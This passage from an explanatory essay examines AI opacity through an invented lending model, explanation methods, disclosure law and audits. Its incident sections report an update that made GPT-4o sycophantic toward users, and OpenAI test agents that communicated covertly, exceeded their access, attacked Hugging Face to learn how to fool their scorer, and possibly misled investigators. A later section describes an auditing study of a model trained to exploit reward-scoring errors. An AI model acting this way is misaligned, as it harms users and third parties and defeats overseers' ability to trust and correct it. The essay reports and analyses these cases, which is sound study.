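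The philosopher Will Fleisher argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that explanations of this kind can be useful even though they work differently from the original model and match it imperfectly. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, falsely assumes that gas molecules do not interact, but it still helps students understand why a gas at constant volume exerts more pressure when heated. Scientists call such a deliberate falsehood an *idealisation*. It makes the model simple enough to grasp, marks some factors as unimportant, and leaves out others that would obscure the pattern of interest. Fleisher argues that a simple model of a neural network can aid understanding in the same way.

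Suppose that, among applicants much like the one the lender refused, the network turns down anyone whose debts exceed 30% of income, unless they have a guarantor. Her debts are 40% of her income and she has no guarantor. "Your debts are too high" leaves out the guarantor, but it correctly answers her question if she wants to know whether paying off debt would get her the loan. The lender can check this by lowering the debt figure and running the network again. A manager who reads the same sentence as a rule for all applicants will wrongly expect the network to refuse similar applicants who have high debts and a guarantor.

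Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, also tie explanation to the question being asked. They argue that a reason counts as a practical explanation if it serves the purpose of the question, helps the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. Fleisher is stricter about justifications, holding that a lender that gives an applicant a false reason has not respected her right to an explanation, even if she found the reason useful.

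The comparison with physics is limited because scientists know fairly well when the ideal gas law fails, while a lender usually doesn't know when its explanations fail. Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree about which facts mattered most in the same decision, and that good uses of them may be rare at present. He claims only that nothing rules out good uses in principle. The remaining task is to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations, which the title of Sullivan (2024) abbreviates as *SIDEs*.

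Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations meant to stand in for a whole model. She herself describes readable models with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. A lender using such a model can show an applicant the one rule that applied to her, and this short explanation is exactly true. A few facts about the applicant may also be enough to settle a neural network's decision, but Barceló and colleagues showed that finding them can take an impractical amount of computing.

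Whether explanation can resolve the opacity, or the opacity is by construction, therefore depends on the question. The lender can find out whether a smaller debt would have changed one decision. Its board may instead want the whole rule for all 10,000 applications, short enough to read at a meeting. If an exact rule of that length exists, the lender should use it in place of the network. Otherwise, any version short enough for the board to read will be wrong about at least one application, and what it leaves out is opacity by construction.

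## What a failure costs when nobody can explain it

A lender can use a network that it can't explain for years without paying anything for the opacity. When the network fails, the opacity can add to the cost in five ways:

- People suffer harm for longer before anyone notices the fault.
- Finding the cause takes longer.
- The lender withdraws more of the system than it needs to, because it can't tell which part is sound.
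- A repair misses the cause, and the fault comes back.
- The people harmed struggle to prove who is liable, and a firm that did nothing wrong struggles to prove that.

### The lender's bill

Suppose the invented lender's software starts to read weekly pay as monthly pay. Of the 10,000 people who apply each month, 500 are paid weekly. The software now understates their incomes by more than three quarters, so the network refuses all 500. It would have refused 300 of them anyway, so the fault causes 200 wrongful refusals a month. If each of those 200 people loses 300 euros, say by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, the harm comes to 60,000 euros a month.

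The lender's overall refusal rate rises by only two percentage points, which could look like a change in who applies. If the lender used a points score, a loan officer who looked up one of the 500 would see few points for income and could check the payslip. The network gives her only a final score. Suppose three months pass before enough complaints arrive for the lender to act.

If the lender knows by then that weekly pay is the problem, loan officers can decide those 500 cases by hand. At 15 minutes each and 40 euros an hour, that costs 5,000 euros a month. If the lender doesn't know, it has to withdraw the model and decide all 10,000 cases by hand, for 100,000 euros a month. That is 2,500 hours of work a month, enough for about 16 full-time staff, whom the lender probably doesn't have.

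Spending 5,000 euros to prevent 60,000 euros of harm is easy to justify, but spending 100,000 looks like a bad bargain, especially since the lender pays and the applicants bear the harm. Opacity therefore gives the lender a reason to leave a faulty model running. This is risky, because a lender that doesn't know the cause of the fault can't be sure the harm will stop at 60,000 euros.

Now suppose the lender withdraws the model and, after two months, blames a change in the economy. The supplier retrains the network on newer loans, but the software still misreads weekly pay. The fault continues for another month, and the lender then spends one more month deciding every application by hand before someone finds the real cause.

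| Cost in euros | Cause known once the lender acts | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the three months before the lender acts | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Decisions by hand until the first repair | 5,000 (one month) | 200,000 (two months) |
| Harm after the failed repair | 0 | 60,000 |
| Decisions by hand until the second repair | 0 | 100,000 |
| Total | 185,000 | 540,000 |

The difference is 355,000 euros, not counting any investigators' pay or compensation. Most of it comes from manually deciding cases that the fault didn't affect. The lender could have avoided this without explaining the network, by comparing refusal rates for weekly and monthly earners. That would have shown where the fault was, so the lender could have withdrawn the model for only 500 cases. The lender needs to know the cause only to repair the model.

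### Faults around the model

Faults can also lie outside the model. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained about poor answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the poor answers came entirely from faults in the software that runs the models for customers.

On 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model began going to servers set up for much longer texts. Anthropic could not easily tell the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. On 29 August, a routine change in how it distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. By then, a second fault was occasionally putting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third was sometimes dropping the most probable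 next word from consideration.

Engineers had seen the dropped word before. In December 2024 they added a workaround for it. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. Whether the symptoms appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic withdrew the new code from two models that had shown signs of the fault, and then from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault there.

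Engineers found all of these faults without having to explain a neural network. For the shortcut, they ran the same code on ordinary processors and got correct results. But the model's opacity probably did make the faults harder to notice, because nobody can work out by hand what Claude should have answered, the way anyone can check the loan formula with a calculator. Anthropic's routine tests missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read.

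### Going back to an earlier version

An organisation that keeps the previous version of a model can return to it before it understands what is wrong with the new one. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update that turned out to be *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

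OpenAI's explanation came later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, and was only an "early assessment". The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check, and that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made things worse. When OpenAI restored the old version, it removed all of the changes, including any that were harmless.

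Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the formal tests and a small trial with users looked good, and the company had no test for sycophancy. It released the update and later called that decision wrong.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI needed much longer to trace an attack by its own AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July and identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI found out when it asked to have certain credentials cancelled and learned that they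 already had been.

There were earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) dates the first known message between supposedly isolated agents to 12 May. In late May, an internal team saw such messages and also saw that the agents had internet access they should not have had. When agents caused an outage in early July, the staff who responded did not understand what the messages meant. They repaired the affected service, accidentally erasing the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new way to communicate. The repair had missed the cause partly because what one team had seen did not reach the people in charge of the response, a problem that research into the inside of the model would not have fixed.

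The explanation of the agents' motive changed over the summer. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI then brought in METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and were less interested in stealing answers. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they got it.

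The investigators could say this much because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. A chain of thought is good evidence of a motive, but it may not accurately reflect what the model computed.

OpenAI could also show which conditions mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A company can act on that result without knowing why the model behaves as it does.

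It is less certain why the model had become so inclined to cheat. OpenAI found that similar behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had rewarded this behaviour, which "may have contributed" to the cheating. It believes the unauthorised messages grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. Both explanations are plausible, but a rise during training doesn't show that the model would have behaved well without that training. This uncertainty about the effects of training is an example of the training-opacity that Søgaard describes.

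Wijk and colleagues could not settle the matter because their investigation did not cover the events in training. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. METR has since called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

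Meanwhile, OpenAI restricted access to the model most involved and paused one kind of training for the models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company reported significant costs and delays, though it was also separately tightening its safeguards because of its next model's abilities.

### Robodebt, a readable rule that did great harm

With a readable model, these companies would have had to do less searching for a cause, but that would not necessarily have prevented harm. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. It relied heavily on *income averaging*, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights.

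Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her yearly income is 26,000 dollars, so averaging gives her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, even those when she earned nothing. Under an invented rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 150 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid 425 dollars each time she claimed. The government bills her 5,525 dollars that she does not owe.

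Anyone who can do this sum can see the mistake. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases during those years, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records. The public inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counted more than 500,000 victims.

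The fault was easy to find and prove because the model was readable, but proof could not make officials stop. Most of the harm a readable model does after its fault becomes public is unrelated to opacity.

### Proving what caused the loss

Someone who wants compensation usually has to show that a fault caused her loss. Suppose one of the lender's 500 weekly earners can prove that the software misread her pay, but not what the network would have decided if it had been read correctly. The fault changed the outcome for 200 of the 500, so the chance that it changed hers is 40%. A court that requires her to show that the fault more likely than not caused her loss would reject her claim and all the others, including those of the 200 people whose outcomes the fault did change.

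The lender could settle every case by running the 500 applications again with the correct pay. The network would approve 200 and refuse 300, and nobody would need to explain how it decided. The rerun would also protect the lender against claims from the 300. A rerun is possible only if someone has kept the applications and the version of the network that processed them, which is one reason to keep logs.

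The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) changes the rules of proof for defective products, which now expressly include software and AI systems. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Damage includes personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of data not used only for work, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). A refused loan that costs an applicant 300 euros is none of these, so she would have to rely on other law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, Micallef Grimaud (2026) notes that such claims remain largely a matter for national law.

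The directive is more useful to a patient injured by an opaque dosing program. If the manufacturer keeps evidence secret, a patient with a plausible case can ask the court to order its disclosure. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the system's complexity would cause the patient "excessive difficulties" in proving them and she can show that they are likely, as Mondaq explains. She must argue that these difficulties exist, but she doesn't have to prove them or explain the AI system's specific workings, according to DataGuidance.

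The program is still opaque, but these presumptions move the burden of that opacity from the patient to the manufacturer, which can still rebut them with evidence. A manufacturer that can't explain its program may find that hard, unless it has kept enough records to rerun the patient's case. The patient still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and a court may disagree with her about what counts as an excessive difficulty.

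Germany published its new product liability act on 27 October 2026. Courts there can order a manufacturer to compile documents that don't yet exist and can order disclosure from suppliers that are not parties to the case, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). But these suppliers may withhold trade secrets, and the court does not presume a defect if they fail to disclose.

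Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt the rules. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved one day earlier. A dosing program sold before then stays under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification or update may bring it under the new one, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

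## What disclosure can fix, and for whom

Most of what an injured patient would need to know about a dosing program existed before the hospital bought it, and the supplier could have disclosed it then. Disclosure can end opacity from secrecy at any stage, provided that the right person gets the right item. For the invented lender and its network, the items and questions match up roughly as follows:

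| Item | Question it answers | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and list of inputs | What is the network for, and which facts about an applicant does it use? | Applicants, the public |
| Training data | Did it learn from people like those it now scores? | The lender, auditors |
| Test results | How often is it wrong, and about whom? | The lender, the public |
| Known failures | Which applications should go to a loan officer instead? | The lender |
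| Code | Does the software handle pay and debts as the supplier claims? | Auditors, court experts |
| Weights | Would the same application get the same score again? | Auditors, court experts |
| Change history | Which version scored this application, and what has changed since? | Auditors, courts |

The items on the list don't explain how an applicant's 50 facts combined to produce her score, but they can be enough to find a fault. When the lender's software began to misread weekly pay, comparing a dated record of software updates with the refusal rates for weekly earners would have pointed to the update responsible.

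### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Suppliers usually put these items into standard documents. A *model card*, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes who built a model, what it is and isn't meant for, and how well it did in tests. A *datasheet*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, describes a dataset, including why and how someone collected it and whom it covers. A *system card* describes a whole product, meaning the model together with the instructions and filters around it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their main models and devote much of them to safety tests.

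Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to give results separately for different groups, because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose the network gets 5% of decisions wrong, and 5% of applicants are paid weekly and the rest monthly. The error rate could be 4% for those paid monthly and 24% for those paid weekly (0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 5%). A lender that sees only the average has no reason to send weekly earners to a loan officer.

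If the supplier provides no model card, the buyer has to do the testing. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in German public administration, describes this as shifting the burden of risk assessment from the provider to the institution that adopts the model. A small lender may be unable to do that assessment. Even when there is a model card, the supplier writes it and can leave out bad results.

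### What companies disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the developers of large general-purpose models tell the public. It has 100 indicators, such as whether a company names its main data sources or describes how it tests for risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM got 95, the highest score in the Index's history. xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

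The fall overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some indicators, made others stricter, and added four companies, all of which scored poorly. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. But some of the decline is real. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, compared with 74% the year before. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

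A company that publishes a model's weights may disclose little else. Of the five companies in the Index that publish weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Anyone can download and run DeepSeek's weights, but they don't include the training data or a record of the risks DeepSeek tested for.

Companies disclose least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects on society. They disclose more about test results, but no company adequately reports how many test questions were already in its training data. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test questions were in a model's training data, and the model gets all of those right, along with 70% of the rest. It scores 76%, but a buyer should expect 70% on new questions.

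The latest edition, from 2025, covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Llama 4, which newer models have since replaced. A high score means that a buyer can find out more about a model before deciding, but it is not evidence that the model is accurate or safe.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. They must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training data. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Help Net Security's *EU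 begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The public therefore gets the summary but not the technical documentation. The summary mainly helps people, such as authors, who want to know whether a company trained on their work. The official template asks for less detail about licensed data, as Slaughter and May point out. In late August 2026 the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 of the recipients had not published a summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish one.

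A company that builds on someone else's model and doesn't get the information it is entitled to can complain to the Commission through a special channel, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. According to INNOQ's *Article 53*, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk, so a company that can download a model's weights may have no right to its documentation.

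The lender's network falls under the rules for high-risk systems, not those for general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. The main duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, which the National Law Review lists among those affected, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Once these duties apply, a supplier must have technical documentation that lets the authorities check whether its system complies, and Article 13 of the AI Act requires it to give buyers instructions that cover accuracy and known risks.

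A system already in use on the starting date is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, although public authorities must still comply by August 2030. If the lender installs its network in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the AI Act may never require the supplier to provide these documents. The lender should therefore ask for them in the contract.

The 2026 regulation also covers a company that turns an existing system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general document-reading program to judge loan applications. The original supplier must share its technical documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may use its system in that way.

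### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Data protection law already gives some rights to people affected by automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts how a woman identified as CK tried to find out why a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

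The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it, and the company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. The company had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In October 2019 the court ruled that this was not enough. The company disclosed nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had complied.

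CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to hand over. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert said the company should also supply the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK showed her to have very good credit, although the actual assessment had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month.

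The Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because such an explanation isn't concise and intelligible. The company can't use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

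The Court held that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that a member state can't decide this in advance, and that the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

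The judgment separates two needs that the expert's list had combined. CK needs a short account she can use to contest the decision, and an expert needs the formula to check whether that account is true. For the bank's applicant, the account might read, "With no missed payments, you would have got the loan." A bank can find such a sentence by rerunning the model with different inputs, even if the model itself is unreadable. But several such sentences may be true, and the bank can choose the one that suits it.

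The right covers only decisions made solely by automated means that significantly affect a person, so a bank may be exempt if a loan officer really makes the decision. But a scoring company isn't exempt merely because its customer sends the refusal. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court of Justice, in an earlier case about the German company SCHUFA, held that a score is an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it. In CK's case, the Court left it to the court in Vienna to decide what she should receive, more than five years after she had won her first ruling.

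### Gaming and trade secrets

Companies often object that disclosure helps people cheat. A spammer who learns that a filter counts the word "please" will stop writing it. Lenders face a smaller problem, because some of the facts they use are hard to fake. If an applicant learns that debts count against her and pays them off, she becomes a better risk. If she learns that nobody checks how long she has been in her job, she may lie about it, but the lender can start checking.

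The objection that disclosure helps people cheat is strongest for exact weights and thresholds. Knowing the error rate or the origin of the training data would do little to help an applicant cheat, so a lender worried about cheating can still publish both. Trade secrecy is also a stronger objection to publishing the weights, because a competitor could use them to copy the network, which a list of its known failures would not allow.

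For the items that do need protection, Burrell proposed an auditor who keeps the details confidential. EU law uses the same idea when it sends trade secrets to a court, and Article 53 of the AI Act requires regulators to keep the documentation they collect confidential. But the person affected then has to trust the auditor. If a judge reads the formula in private and says the company's account is accurate, CK can't check that for herself. An auditor can reduce this problem by publishing the tests and their results while keeping the formula secret.

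### People who can't use what they receive

Even the judges in CK's case needed an expert to tell them what to ask for. The usual remedy for lack of expertise is an *expert intermediary*, such as a statistician, regulator or consumer group, who reads the material for others.

If an expert charges 1,500 euros to examine a scoring system, someone refused a phone contract that costs 120 euros a year is unlikely to hire her. But if a consumer group commissions one report for 1,000 people whom the same system has refused, it costs 1.50 euros each. A shared report works best for questions about the system as a whole, such as whether it is fair to people who are paid weekly. Each applicant may still need someone to look at her own file.

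A plain-language notice is easier to use. The GDPR requires companies to give people information in a concise and easily accessible form. A useful notice from the lender would list the facts it used about the applicant, name a change that would have led to a different result, and tell her how to object. If the notice lists her income as a quarter of what she earns, she can find the mistake with a payslip and no training. However, the lender writes the notice, and an applicant can't tell what the lender has left out.

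Ananny and Crawford object that people who can see a system may still be unable to understand or govern it. This holds for a network's weights, but the objection is weaker where a person only needs a fact that someone can look up, such as which data trained the network. Getting the power to change a decision is harder, as the victims of Robodebt found, so disclosure needs to come with a right to contest the decision and someone who can order a change. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in CK's case, holding that the main purpose of the explanation was to let her contest the result.

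### What auditors can find out

How much an auditor can establish depends on the access she has. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues compare three kinds. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With *white-box* access, she can also examine and alter the model's inner workings, including its weights. *Outside-the-box* access covers records such as the training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

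Black-box access is enough to measure how often something goes wrong. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 of the lender's past applications, chosen at random, through the model and never sees a certain fault. If the fault affected one application in 1,000, she would have only about a 5% chance of missing it (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so she can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than ten of the 10,000 applications each month. But she learns little about how the model handles a new kind of applicant, or about a fault that someone could trigger on purpose. She also has to trust that the supplier let her test the version the lender uses.

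With the weights, an auditor can calculate at once how a tiny change in each input would affect the score. For the lender's network this is only a convenience, because she could get almost the same result from 51 queries, one for the original application and one for each of its 50 inputs. It matters much more for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs to try them all, because the calculation can guide her towards ones that make the model misbehave. She can also briefly retrain a copy to see whether the model can still do something it normally refuses to do.

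Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether greater access to a model helps auditors in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring used during training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data discovered the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. The experiment was small, and because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, it can't show which of them explains the other teams' success.

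For some questions, records are more useful than a model's weights. Investigators used transcripts, not weights, to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Similarly, the lender's auditor would need the supplier's emails and test reports to find out whether the supplier knew about a fault before the sale.

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can work in a secure environment, under a legal duty of confidentiality, without taking the weights away. The Commission is building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). For some AI systems, the 2026 regulation lets the AI Office enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff, order access to the system and appoint independent auditors.

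Those powers cover systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most others, including the lender's network. A buyer that wants its own auditor to see the weights and records has to negotiate that access before signing, since few suppliers offer it unasked. Stanford HAI found that IBM was the only one of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index to give outsiders such as auditors access to its training data.

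## Explaining a single decision after the fact

An auditor with the weights and records can learn a lot about how the lender's network behaves in general. But an applicant wants to know about one decision, and the lender usually has no record that explains it, so someone has to produce an explanation afterwards. It might show how much each fact in her application contributed to her score, or identify a change that would have got her the loan. If the model is a language model, it can also write out reasons. Any of these explanations can sound right without accurately reflecting how the model reached its decision.

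### Dividing a score among the facts

Suppose a model predicts default from an applicant's income and debts. It gives a typical applicant a risk of 0.10 and one applicant a risk of 0.60. A *feature attribution* divides the difference of 0.50 between her income and her debts.

The first step is to run the model with only one of her facts. It can't run with a blank, so the other fact takes the typical applicant's value. With her income and typical debts the risk is 0.20, and with her debts and a typical income it is 0.30. How much each fact adds depends on which one comes first:

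| Order | Income adds | Debts add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Debts first | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The averages in the last row are the *Shapley values* of the two facts. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members. In general, a fact's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the prediction over all the orders in which the facts could arrive. If there are n facts, and v(S) is the prediction from the facts in a set S, the Shapley value of fact j is

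φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before j. With 50 facts there are about 10^15 sets, so SHAP, a widely used program for this calculation, works from a sample of them. It also fills in missing facts from many training cases rather than from one typical applicant.

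Shapley values always add up to the difference they divide (0.20 + 0.30 = 0.60 − 0.10), but they don't show how the facts work together. A second model might give 0.10 to the typical applicant, 0.30 with only this applicant's income, 0.40 with only her debts, and 0.60 with both. Income adds 0.20 and debts add 0.30 in either order, so the attributions are the same as in the first model, even though the two facts don't interact here and in the first model they raise the output much more together than separately.

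This matters if she wants to reapply. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.25, and she reduces her debts to the typical level. She would now get the loan under the first model, which would put her risk at 0.20, but not under the second, which would put it at 0.30.

Some other methods measure only how the score changes near the applicant's own figures. A *gradient* measures how fast the score changes when one fact changes very slightly. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of her application, runs the model on them, and fits a linear formula to the results, much like the loan formula with four weights. The fitted weights are the explanation. In an image, every pixel is a fact, and a *saliency map* colours each pixel by its attribution, so that a doctor can see which part of an X-ray affected a diagnosis. Integrated Gradients, a common way to make such maps, adds up the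 gradients along a path from a baseline image, such as an all-black one, to the real image.

### What attributions cannot tell

An applicant who sees a large positive attribution for her debts will probably conclude that she should pay some off. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that an inference like this may be no better than a guess. Two invented networks that use only one fact, debts as a share of income, show why:

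| Debts as a share of income | Risk, network A | Risk, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (typical applicant) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 35% | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 40% (this applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Debts get an attribution of 0.50 in both networks, because no other input accounts for any of the difference. But if she reduces her debts from 40% to 35% of her income, her risk falls in network A and rises in network B.

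The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. It must be *complete*, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score for the baseline cases. It must also be *linear*, so that when facts don't interact, each gets the attribution it would get by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose someone uses only the attributions to decide whether the risk near the applicant's figures rises or falls with debt. Her sensitivity is how often she detects a falling risk when it is falling, and her specificity is how often she correctly accepts that it is rising. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, in the worst case,

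specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The method does no better than a coin toss. If it detects 90% of falling risks whatever the network, it will be wrong 90% of the time on some networks where the risk is rising.

The theorem needs only mild assumptions. The fact must be able to take a range of values around the applicant's own, some of the baseline cases must lie outside the range she asks about, and the type of model must be flexible enough to change its behavior outside that range while keeping it the same inside, as neural networks usually are. Like the table, the proof holds the network's behavior fixed near the applicant and changes it further away to make the attribution equal any chosen number.

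A network trained on real loans may not have such awkward bends, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approvals. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to judge if raising a given feature would raise the output, and if the output depended on that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The problem therefore also occurs in networks that weren't built to cause it.

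Despite the theorem, attributions are reliable if the model is linear, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. A Shapley value is also still a correct answer to the question of how to split the difference between two scores. And anyone who can run the model can find out how it behaves by changing the inputs and running it again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing any of ten features by 5% shifts the output by more than 1%. The test would raise no false alarms and detect over 90% of real effects. For a network as small as the lender's, that many runs would take very little computing.

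One result in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) is more pessimistic. It shows that attribution to single features can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated. The paper also proves a positive result for attribution to groups of features. The lender could similarly report the effect of combined features for the first pair of models. In the first model, her income adds 0.10, her debts add 0.20 and the combination adds another 0.20. In the second, her income adds 0.20, her debts add 0.30 and the combination adds nothing. These figures distinguish the two models, but a network with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs to report, and more combinations if three facts can interact.

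### Changes that would have reversed the decision

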